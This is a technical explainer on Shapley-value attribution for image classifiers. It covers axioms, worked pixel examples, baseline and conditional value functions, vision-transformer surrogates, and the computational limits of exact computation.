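# Shapley-value attribution of neural network predictions to image pixels, and how component maps add up

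## What Shapley values are and how they apply to pixels

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together among its members. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Machine learning researchers now use it to divide a neural network's output among the parts of its input. If a network gives a photograph a score for "dog", the rule assigns each pixel, or each patch of pixels, a positive or negative number as its share of that score. The numbers can be drawn over the photograph, for example in red for positive and blue for negative, to make a map of each part's contribution to the score.

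### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into class scores. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Layer after layer transforms them, each working on the output of the one before, until a much shorter vector remains, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. These numbers are the components. A final linear layer then multiplies every component by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does this once for each class, with separate weights:

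z(c) = b(c) + w(c,1) × h(1) + w(c,2) × h(2) + … + w(c,K) × h(K)

Here h(1) to h(K) are the components, w(c,1) to w(c,K) are the weights for class c, and b(c) is the constant. The result, z(c), is the logit of class c, a raw score that can be any number. The last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

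In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) explained the predictions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, then two dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, and a softmax over the ten digits.

### Dividing a score among pixels

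Attribution would be easy if a network were linear, because each pixel would add its weight times the difference between its actual value and a reference value, regardless of the other pixels. Lundberg and Lee show that this product is the pixel's Shapley value in a linear model with independent inputs, when the reference is each input's average. Real networks have nonlinear steps between the pixels and the logit, so the effect of one pixel depends on which others are visible.

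The obvious way to measure each pixel's importance is to cover one pixel at a time and note how far the score falls. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, call this occlusion. It gives misleading results when parts of the image duplicate each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with the logical expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either 1 leaves the result unchanged, so neither seems to matter, although together they determine the result. Similarly, if a network needed only one of a dog's two ears to recognize it, occlusion would give neither ear any credit.

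Their remedy is to hide the values in every combination. With both values unknown, the chance that the expression equals 1 is 3/4. Knowing either value, or both, raises the chance to 1. The Shapley value divides this gain of 1/4 equally between them, 1/8 each.

To do the same with an image takes some vocabulary. A player is the unit that receives an attribution: a pixel, a square patch or an irregular region. A coalition is a set of players left visible while all the others are removed. A network needs a full grid of numbers, so "removing" a pixel really means putting something else in its place, and these replacement values (grey, a blur, samples from other images) are the baseline. The value function, v(S), is the chosen network output when only coalition S is visible. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in v when i joins:

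v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these terms with a company. Here v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work, and the marginal contribution of one more employee is the extra profit the company makes when that person comes in too. This amount depends on who else is working that day. To set pay, the company has to reduce each employee's different marginal contributions to one figure, and a pixel map likewise needs one figure for each pixel.

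### The formula in two forms

Shapley's answer is to average. Reveal the players one at a time in some order, starting from the fully masked image, and record how much v changes when player i appears. Do this for every possible order and take the mean. With d players there are d! orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and if Pre(i) stands for the set of players that come before i in a given order, the Shapley value φ(i) is

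φ(i) = (1 / d!) × Σ ( v(Pre(i) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i)) ), summed over all d! orders.

Many of these terms are repeats. Only the set of players already visible matters to v, and not the order in which they arrived, so the terms can be grouped by coalition. That gives the subset form:

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over every coalition S without i,

where |S| is the number of players in S. The weight looks odd but comes from simple counting, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out. For S to be exactly the set in front of i, the members of S must come first, in any of |S|! arrangements. Then comes i, and then everyone else, in any of (d − |S| − 1)! arrangements. Multiply the two counts, divide by d!, and the weight is the share of all orders in which i meets precisely that coalition.

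The coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/d. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in value when player i joins a coalition chosen by picking a size from 0 to d − 1 at random, then a coalition of that size at random. Because there are fewer small and large coalitions than middle-sized ones, each small or large coalition has more weight. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, so there are too many to list for a full-size image.

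### Three pixels, six orders

An image with only three pixels has eight coalitions. Suppose a single logit takes the following values on the eight masked images.

| Visible pixels | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The logit is 1.5 for the whole image and 0.5 for the fully masked one, so the pixels share a difference of 1. If the pixels are revealed in the order 2, 1, 3, the logit starts at 0.5, falls to −0.5 with pixel 2, rises to 1.5 with pixel 1 and stays there with pixel 3. The marginal contributions are −1 for pixel 2, 2 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 3. The other orders work the same way.

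| Order | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The attributions are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. The subset form gives the same values with fewer terms. Pixel 1 can join four coalitions (the empty set, pixel 2, pixel 3, or both), with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Its marginal contributions to them are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so its value is 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.

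Because a Shapley value is an average, it can hide how much a pixel's effect varies between coalitions. Pixel 2 has a Shapley value of 0.5, but it doesn't raise the logit by 0.5 in any coalition. It lowers the logit by 1 when it appears alone and raises it by 2 when it completes the image.

The minus sign on pixel 3 means that revealing the pixel, averaged over all orders, lowers the output compared with leaving the baseline in its place. Similarly, in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Titanic example, travelling third class has a negative contribution because it lowers a passenger's predicted chance of survival. Deleting pixel 3 from the full picture would not raise the logit, however, because the logit is 1.5 with or without pixel 3 when pixels 1 and 2 are visible. Pixel 3 lowers the logit only when it is revealed first or when pixel 1 is the only pixel already visible. Occlusion, which tests only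 removal from the full image, would give the three pixels 2, 2 and 0, a total of 4, although the total to be distributed is only 1.

So a Shapley map is not a list of pixels to delete. Sarpong and Commey make a related point about choosing input features for a model, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the properties that define the Shapley value do not make it a sound basis for that choice. A negative share of the "dog" logit also doesn't make a pixel evidence for "cat", because the "cat" logit is a separate output with its own table of eight values.

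### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders is a natural idea, but other averages are possible, and the case for this one rests on four properties, or axioms.

Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to v(all players) minus v(no players). If the "dog" logit is 7 for the whole photograph and 2 when all of it is grey, the pixel attributions must sum to 5. Shapley values meet this requirement because the contributions in each row of the table of orders are successive steps from the masked image to the full one. Every row therefore has the same total, and the averages across rows add up to that total too.

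Under the symmetry axiom, two players receive the same attribution if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. For example, two identical pixels receive the same attribution if the network averages them before doing anything else. Under the null player axiom, a player that never changes v receives zero, such as a pixel in a margin that the network crops off before its first layer.

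Linearity means that the Shapley values of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the individual games' Shapley values. If a score is twice the output of a fur detector plus the output of an ear detector, its map is twice the fur map plus the ear map. Ancona and colleagues state the axiom for a network that is a weighted combination of two sub-networks. The final linear layer of a classifier is likewise a weighted combination of components.

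The Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies all four axioms, a theorem stated in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022). The theorem assumes that the empty coalition is worth 0, but a fully masked image usually has a nonzero score, such as 0.5 in the example. Subtracting that score from every entry in the table fixes this without changing any marginal contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko include this subtraction in their value function.

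Dropping any one of the axioms allows other attribution rules. Without symmetry, one could pick a single order and use its row of the table as the answer. Without the null player axiom, one could split the total equally among all pixels, including those in the cropped margin. Without linearity, one could split it equally among the pixels that are not null players, which would give an uninformative map of 1/3 each in the three-pixel image. Without efficiency, one could use the Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey describe as giving every coalition equal weight. Suppose a score rises by 1 only when three pixels are all visible. The Shapley value gives each pixel 1/3, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4 because adding a pixel raises the score for only one of the four coalitions it can join. The Banzhaf map therefore leaves a quarter of the score unassigned.

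Sarpong and Commey use simple games to outline the proof that Shapley values are unique. Each of these games has value 1 when every member of some set T is visible and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine each player's share in such a game. Players outside T are null players and get 0, while those inside are interchangeable and must split the 1 equally. Every game in which the empty coalition has value 0 can be written as a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the shares in that game too.

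For the three pixels, once 0.5 has come off every entry, the sum has four terms:

- −1 whenever pixel 2 is visible
- −1 whenever pixel 3 is visible
- +2 when pixels 1 and 2 are both visible
- +1 when pixels 2 and 3 are both visible

Pixel 1 gets half of the 2 it shares with pixel 2, which is 1. Pixel 2 gets its own −1, half of that 2, and half of the 1 it shares with pixel 3, for a total of 0.5. Pixel 3 gets its own −1 and half of that 1, for a total of −0.5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko start by defining a feature's contribution this way, as an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, and then prove that the result is the Shapley value. This is perhaps the most informative of the three descriptions for pixels, because it shows that any effect pixels have only as a group is divided evenly among them, even if a person looking at the image would say that one of them mattered more.

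### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley's original purpose was to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), he objects that game theory had no general way to do this, and he derives one from three axioms. There are three rather than four because, in the version given in Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom also covers null players.

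The later paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. It applies the value to a market in gloves, where a matching pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the owners of the right gloves get about 17 cents each. Under pure competition, the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are more of them than left gloves. The right gloves are like the dog's two ears because only one is needed, but the Shapley value gives both some credit.

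Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to single predictions of a classifier. Their earlier method retrained the model on every subset of features. Their 2010 method uses the trained model as it is and averages its output over possible values of the hidden features. When there are too many feature orders to list, it samples them at random. They tested it on 23 data sets, mostly tables with a few dozen columns at most. The largest had 279 features, and a single explanation for it could take more than an hour on a laptop. They judged the method less suitable beyond several hundred features, and even a thumbnail image has more than that if every pixel is a player.

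Most people now know the approach as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the name Lundberg and Lee gave it. They noticed that six existing methods all produce explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature present. They proved that Shapley values are the only explanations of this form that meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation. The proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, which characterises the Shapley value without using linearity.

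The researchers also tested whether people find such explanations sensible. Participants divided credit for a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 with either symptom alone but 2 with both. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, the average of a gain of 5 when it comes first and a loss of 3 when it comes second. Participants' answers matched these values much more closely than those from rival methods. On the digit network, the researchers masked the 20% of pixels that each method picked as best for turning an 8 into a 3, and the methods whose estimates were closer to Shapley values did better. That comparison covered only 20 images and one pair of digits, so it is weak evidence for pixel maps in general.

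Their uniqueness theorem also assumes a fixed rule for what the model receives in place of an absent feature. Under a different rule, the same network and image define a different game, and the Shapley values can change.

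## Defining the game: output, regions and removal

To define a game from a network and a photograph, the analyst has to decide which number to explain, which parts of the image to treat as players, and what to feed the network in place of a hidden part. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the effects. Choosing Shapley values determines only how the effects are summarised.

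### Logit, difference or probability

The simplest output to explain is the logit of one class. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses this logit as the value function v(S) and keeps the class fixed for every coalition. If the network labels a half-masked dog as a cushion, v(S) is still the "dog" logit. The map then shows which regions raised or lowered the "dog" logit. Because a logit is a weighted sum of components, the component maps can add up to the logit's map.

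But a high logit doesn't guarantee a high probability. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 3 to all of them changes no probability. If adding a sharp, bright patch to any coalition raised every logit by 3, the patch would get +3 on the dog map without making "dog" any more likely.

Subtracting the logit of a second class removes such shared effects. The difference z(dog) − z(cat) equals the natural logarithm of p(dog) / p(cat), so it measures how strongly the network favors dog over cat. Suppose a patch of fur raises the dog logit by 2 and the cat logit by 3, whatever else is visible. The patch gets +2 on the dog map but −1 on the difference map. By linearity, the difference map is the dog map minus the cat map, and it needs no extra evaluations because each run of the network produces all the logits. The difference ignores all other classes, so it can be strongly positive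 for a photograph that the network classifies as a fox.

A probability takes all the classes into account, and its map shows how much each region changed the network's confidence, in units that most readers understand. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) and *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) both explain class probabilities. But softmax is nonlinear, so component maps do not add up to a probability map. A logit or a difference of logits is therefore better for tracing a score back to components.

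### Pixels, patches or segments

The choice of players determines how fine the map is and how many coalitions there are.

| Player | Number in a 224×224 image | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour channel of a pixel | 150,528 | about 10^45,300 |
| Pixel | 50,176 | about 10^15,100 |
| 16×16 patch | 196 | about 10^59 |
| Segment (if there are 20) | 20 | about 1 million |

Treating each colour channel as a separate player is rarely worthwhile, because some coalitions then reveal a pixel's red value but not its green or blue. In such a coalition, a white pixel on a black baseline turns bright red, a colour found in neither the photograph nor the baseline.

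Whole pixels have a different weakness, which is redundancy. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a network's filters combine many of them, so greying out one pixel of a dog's ear often has no effect on the score. Suppose an ear covers 400 pixels and the dog logit rises by 4 as soon as any 100 of them are visible. Removing up to 300 ear pixels from the full image then changes nothing. The Shapley values of the ear's pixels still sum to 4, but each one is small. A pixel affects the score only when it is exactly the hundredth ear pixel to appear, which happens in one order out of 400, so its value is 4/400, or 0.01. If the whole ear were one player, its value would be 4.

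Grouping pixels assumes that they belong together. The pixels in a patch appear and disappear as a unit, so the map can't show that one half of the patch raised the score and the other half lowered it. Grouping can also change the balance between regions. Take again the score that rises by 1 only when three pixels are all visible, which gives each pixel 1/3. If two of them become one patch, there are two players and each gets 1/2, so the patch gets less than the 2/3 its pixels had before. (This doesn't happen in the three-pixel example with the table of eight values. Its effects involve at most two pixels at a time, and merging any two of its pixels gives the sum of their separate values.)

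*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists several kinds of region that can serve as players: patches, superpixels (small areas of similar colour), boxes that may contain an object, and the outlines of recognised objects. A grid of patches is simple and the same for every image, but it cuts through features such as eyes and ears. Segments follow visible edges, which makes the map easier to read, but their outlines can reveal what was removed, as when a grey hole has the shape of a dog. Covert, Kim and Lee point out that a network retrained on masked images can exploit the shape and position of what is missing. Some methods work through a hierarchy of regions, from coarse to fine, instead of using a single grid.

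Players need not be regions of the image. de Mijolla and colleagues argue that single pixels mean little to most users, and that a pixel map can't show whether, say, a person's age influenced a prediction. One of their alternatives is to split the image into patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine texture, and make each pattern a player. They compared two classifiers of small photographs, one of them trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors. The resistant network relied mainly on low frequencies, and the ordinary one was more sensitive to high frequencies. An alteration that changed the ordinary network's answer from "horse" to "ship" worked through the high frequencies. A map of locations would not have shown this, but a frequency map doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies.

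### Fixed baselines and blur

The simplest way to hide a pixel is to give it a fixed value. If x is the image and x′ the baseline, then

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ everywhere else),

where f is the chosen output. Each coalition takes one evaluation.

A two-pixel example shows how much depends on x′. An edge detector covers a left pixel with brightness a and a right pixel with brightness b, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its output is 3 × max(0, a − b), so it responds only when the left pixel is brighter. In the image to be explained, the left pixel is white and the right one is black, so the output is 3.

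| Baseline | v(none) | v(left) | v(right) | v(both) | Left pixel's value | Right pixel's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three maps are exact Shapley values that add up to 3, but the black baseline gives all the credit to the white pixel and the white baseline gives it all to the black pixel. A pixel that already has the baseline's value is a null player, because revealing it changes nothing. With a black baseline, a dog's black nose gets zero credit even if the network depends on it.

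Sarpong and Commey warn about this when discussing integrated gradients, an attribution method that also needs a baseline. They write that black pixels are themselves features, and that the average of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey image. Grey is often closer than black to the colours in a photograph, but it causes the same problem for grey objects.

Some fields have a natural baseline. For medical CT scans, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) replaces hidden regions with −1024, the value for air on the scanner's density scale. This avoids adding false dense tissue, although the paper concedes that the masked scans may be unlike the training data. A baseline of zero also means different things in different problems. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that predict physical fields, notes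 that zero means an absence of heat in a heat problem. In a model of fluid moving through porous material, setting permeability to zero adds an obstacle that blocks the flow.

Blurring the hidden parts keeps the broad colours and layout, and the result looks more like a photograph. However, a clear blue sky looks almost the same when blurred, so it gets almost no credit. A blur baseline therefore measures what a region's fine detail adds to the score, not what its overall colour contributes.

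In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) looked for a baseline that removes information while keeping images reasonably close to the network's training images. They tested eleven, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels, and none did both. The baselines that removed information best also produced the images least like the training images. Filling the gaps with plausible content from an inpainting model did not solve the problem. The network also confidently assigned a class to most images made up entirely of the baseline.

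If a plain grey image already scores 2 for "dog", those 2 points are an artifact of how the network handles grey, and the Shapley map leaves them out. Picard and colleagues study tests that score maps by deleting pixels, which use the same kind of masked image as Shapley maps. They propose an artificial baseline image, generated so that every value entering the final layer is zero. If that worked perfectly, v(none) would equal the constant b(c), and the map would divide up exactly the weighted sum of the components.

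### Averages over other images

Another option is to fill the hidden pixels from many other photographs and average the results. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that the resulting map is the average of the maps obtained by using each reference photograph as a fixed baseline. This follows from linearity. If the edge detector's reference is a black image half the time and a white image the other half, each pixel gets the average of 3 and 0, which is 1.5.

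An average attribution can hide large positive and negative values that cancel out. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals, and the hour of the day has an average attribution close to zero. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references, the hour has the largest attribution of any feature, positive in some and negative in others. They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean.

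They also suggest choosing references to fit the question. To explain why an essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A− rather than with every essay submitted. Similarly, a map of a husky made with wolf photographs as references shows what makes the network's output for this husky differ from its output for wolves. Using more references takes more computation, since 50 references require 50 evaluations for every coalition.

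Pasting part of a dog into a photograph of a kitchen still produces an odd image. The conditional expectation avoids this by averaging only over images that agree with the visible pixels:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S ].

Hidden pixels can be filled in by sampling from their conditional distribution given the visible pixels. If a dog's body is visible and its head is hidden, the filled-in part will nearly always contain a dog's head. Covert, Lundberg and Lee argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability.

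The difficulty is that no data set contains enough matching images. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that estimating the conditional expectation directly from the training data gives every feature the same attribution when every feature value is unique. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 numbers, so probably no other photograph contains exactly the same patch in the same place. Revealing any one patch then leaves only the original image as a match, so the first patch revealed gets the entire difference in score and later patches add nothing. Each patch comes first in 1/196 of the orders, so all 196 get the same value and the map is uniform. To be useful, the conditional expectation has to come from a model that generalises beyond exact matches.

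### Masked attention and surrogate networks

With vision transformers, patches can be removed without choosing a replacement colour. These networks turn each patch into a vector called a token. In every attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from all tokens, with weights set by a softmax. Covert, Kim and Lee hide a patch by setting its scores to a very large negative number before that softmax, which makes its weights zero. They do this in every layer, so the output is the same as if the network had received only the visible patches.

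That removes the patch completely, but a network trained only on whole images may still respond badly to incomplete ones. The remedy is a surrogate, a copy of the network that receives further training on masked images. If f(x) is the original network's list of class probabilities for the whole image and g(x_S) is the surrogate's list when only coalition S is visible, the training minimises

E over images x and coalitions S of KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ).

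The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is the sum over classes of p × log(p / q), which is zero when p and q are identical. For each training example, the researchers choose the number of visible patches at random, with every number equally likely, then choose that many patches.

The surrogate can't know what the hidden patches contain, so its best strategy is to hedge. Fix the visible patches and consider all the images that could complete them. The part of the average loss that depends on the surrogate's answer q is −Σ p̄ × log q, where p̄ is the average of the original network's predictions over those images. This is smallest when q equals p̄. The ideal surrogate therefore satisfies

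g(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S ],

which is the conditional expectation from above, and it takes one evaluation per coalition.

This result applies to probabilities, not logits. Suppose the classes are dog and cat, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for one completion and 0.5 for another, equally likely one. The ideal surrogate outputs 0.745, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.07, whereas the average of the two original logit differences is about 2.30. To estimate expected logits or components, the surrogate has to be trained to predict them directly, with squared error as the loss, because predicting the average also minimises squared error.

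Covert, Kim and Lee compared seven ways of removing patches on three data sets: ten classes of ImageNet photographs, X-rays of bones and joints, and pictures of 37 cat and dog breeds. Five methods left the original network unchanged: masking attention before the softmax, masking it after the softmax, setting patches to zero, setting tokens to zero, and substituting random patches from other images. The other two trained the network for 50 more passes through the training data, with either masked attention or zeroed patches. The researchers then removed patches at random and measured the KL divergence of the resulting prediction from the prediction for the whole image.

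Most methods did well with fewer than 25% of the patches (about 49 of the 196) missing. As more were removed, the unchanged networks' predictions moved further from the original prediction. The two fine-tuned networks were about equally good and were the best at every level of removal, so the extra training mattered more than masked attention. The KL divergence favours the fine-tuned networks because they were trained to reduce it, but the results for accuracy were similar.

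The poor results at high levels of removal matter greatly for Shapley values because coalitions of each size have the same total weight. About three quarters of a patch's value therefore comes from images with more than a quarter of the patches missing. A network that handles only light masking gives unreliable values for most of the game.

### Baseline games against conditional games

The Shapley uniqueness theorem applies only once v is fixed, so it doesn't help in choosing among these value functions. Sundararajan and Najmi object that researchers cite it to justify methods that use different value functions and get very different results for the same prediction. They favour a fixed baseline and support this with a uniqueness theorem about the network itself. Its axioms include linearity, symmetry and zero credit for inputs that the network ignores. They also require that changing a feature's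 units doesn't affect the attributions, and that raising a feature's value never lowers its attribution if the output never falls as that feature rises. But this theorem takes the baseline as given, so it provides no basis for choosing between the black and white baselines in the edge-detector example.

Their main complaint about conditional games is that they give credit to inputs the network doesn't use. In Merrick and Taly's example, a model recommends hiring every man and no women, and ignores whether applicants lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the conditional game gives each feature 0.05. Lifting gets credit because every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. If the game instead fills in hidden features from randomly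 chosen applicants, being male gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0.

The same thing can happen in an image. Suppose a network crops off the margin of every photograph, and the margin of a cow photograph shows grass. In a conditional game the grass gets credit, since it makes a cow in the centre more likely. The grass does carry information about the network's output, but the network doesn't use it, so the credit is misleading if we want to know what the network computes.

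Conditional games are linear as long as the players and the removal rule stay the same, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Adding component maps relies on this. Sundararajan and Najmi say that conditional games violate linearity, but their example changes the players. It has two features, x and y, and two functions, y² and x. They compute y's attribution for each function with only that function's own input as a player, and then for the sum with both inputs as players. If both features are players throughout, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets for the sum.

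The objection to baseline games is that they depend on how the network responds to unnatural images. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many scattered black pixels as "dog". With a black baseline, that tendency could strongly affect the map for an image of a real dog.

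It also makes deliberate deception possible. Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict income with a built-in bias about sex, then retrained it to reverse the bias only on unrealistic inputs. The two versions made the same prediction for more than 99% of test cases. After retraining, the apparent importance of sex fell sharply in the baseline games. It fell less in the conditional games, but still by more than half.

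Yeh and colleagues prove that, with a finite training set, a flexible enough surrogate that fully minimises its training loss will match the average over exact matches in the data, which brings back the blank map. Real surrogates avoid this only to the extent that their training prevents memorising, so it makes sense to check their loss on held-out images.

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise that multiplies the output for each masked image by the image's estimated probability, so that unrealistic images count for little. With this weighting, the importance of sex fell only slightly in their income experiment. But the attributions no longer add up to a difference in the network's score, because they partly explain how typical the image is. On 50 ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels that the ordinary baseline maps ranked highest reduced the network's output a little faster than removing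 those that the compromise ranked highest.

A fixed baseline is the most direct choice for adding up component maps. It uses the original network and gives no credit to pixels that the network ignores. Changing the baseline can move all the credit from one pixel to another, so the map is worth repeating with a second one, and *OperatorSHAP* recommends always reporting the baseline with the map. A surrogate is better suited to showing what the visible patches reveal about the prediction. But fine-tuning changes its weights, so the values entering its final layer are no longer the components of the original network.

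## Exact computation and its limits

Once the output, the players and the removal rule are fixed, computing exact Shapley values only requires enough evaluations of the network. The direct method, enumeration, runs the network once on each of the 2^d masked images, where d is the number of players, and stores the outputs in a table. The Shapley values can then be calculated from the stored outputs with arithmetic alone.

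Every stored value serves every player. To see this, split the subset form of the Shapley value into its positive and negative parts:

φ(i) = Σ ( (|S| − 1)! × (d − |S|)! / d! ) × v(S), summed over every coalition S with i,

minus Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × v(S), summed over every coalition S without i.

In the three-pixel example, the coalitions with pixel 1 have values 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Their weighted sum is 5/6. The coalitions without pixel 1 have values 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 and the same weights, so their weighted sum is −1/6. The difference, 1, is pixel 1's Shapley value, as before. The same eight coalition values, with different signs and weights, give the Shapley values of pixels 2 and 3.

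Going through the orders one by one would take far more work, because sixteen patches have about 21 trillion orders but only 65,536 distinct masked images. The table shows how fast the number of images grows, assuming a fixed baseline and 1,000 evaluations per second.

| Players | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | half a second |
| 16 | 65,536 | 66 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
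| 25 | about 34 million | 9 hours |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 580 million years |
| 196 | about 10^59 | 3 × 10^48 years |

Exact computation for 16 patches would take almost an hour with 50 reference photographs instead of a fixed baseline. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more players. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players.

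### Why no shortcut works for every network

No algorithm can avoid this growth for all networks unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* for networks with sigmoid units (smooth versions of an on-off switch), even with a fixed baseline. Their proof relies on weighted voting games, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise.

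Suppose four parties have 26, 26, 26 and 22 seats, and a majority takes 51. The party with 22 seats can turn a losing coalition into a winning one only if that coalition already has between 29 and 50 seats, but the other parties can only combine to make 26, 52 or 78. It is therefore a null player with a Shapley value of zero, although it holds more than a fifth of the seats. Any party that can make at least one losing coalition win has a positive value, because adding a party never makes a winning coalition lose.

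With four parties this is easy to check. With hundreds of parties of different sizes, it requires searching for a group whose seat total falls in a certain range, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case. A steep sigmoid unit can approximate the vote if its weights are the seat counts and its output jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at the quota. Its exact Shapley values would show which parties are null players. So a method that computed exact Shapley values quickly for all sigmoid networks would also solve the voting problem quickly.

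The same research shows that exact values for a fixed baseline can be computed in polynomial time if a model adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Polynomial time grows as a power of the problem's size instead of doubling with each player. This is possible because linearity lets the algorithm treat each tree separately. If the trees vote on a class instead, the problem becomes NP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method unless the same conjecture fails. The problem is NP-hard even for a single decision tree if the removal rule uses conditional expectations taken from a finite data set.

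### Proving bounds for many coalitions at once

These are worst-case results, and a particular network may behave much more simply on a particular image. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this with techniques from network verification, which proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, sorts the coalitions into groups in which some players are always visible, some are always hidden, and the rest can be either.

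VeriSHAP then passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. Continuing layer by layer gives a lower and an upper limit that hold for every coalition in the group. If the limits are equal, the group needs no further splitting. Otherwise the algorithm picks a free player and splits the group in two, with that player visible in one half and hidden in the other.

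In the three-pixel example, pixel 1 adds either 0 or 2 to the logit. With all four coalitions of the other pixels in one group, we know only that its Shapley value lies between 0 and 2. Splitting the group on pixel 2 gives the exact value, because pixel 1 adds 0 when pixel 2 is hidden and 2 when pixel 2 is visible, regardless of pixel 3. Each half has a total weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1, calculated from two groups instead of four separate coalitions.

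On a network that recognises handwritten digits, VeriSHAP found the exact values for an 8×8 grid of patches in 34 seconds, although the game has more than 10^19 coalitions. After 25 seconds, the limits on the values were tight enough to show the pattern of the map. The researchers explain that the value function was constant over many coalitions. This is probably partly because most of a digit image is black, and a black patch is a null player when the baseline is also black. A photograph with a grey baseline has few such patches.

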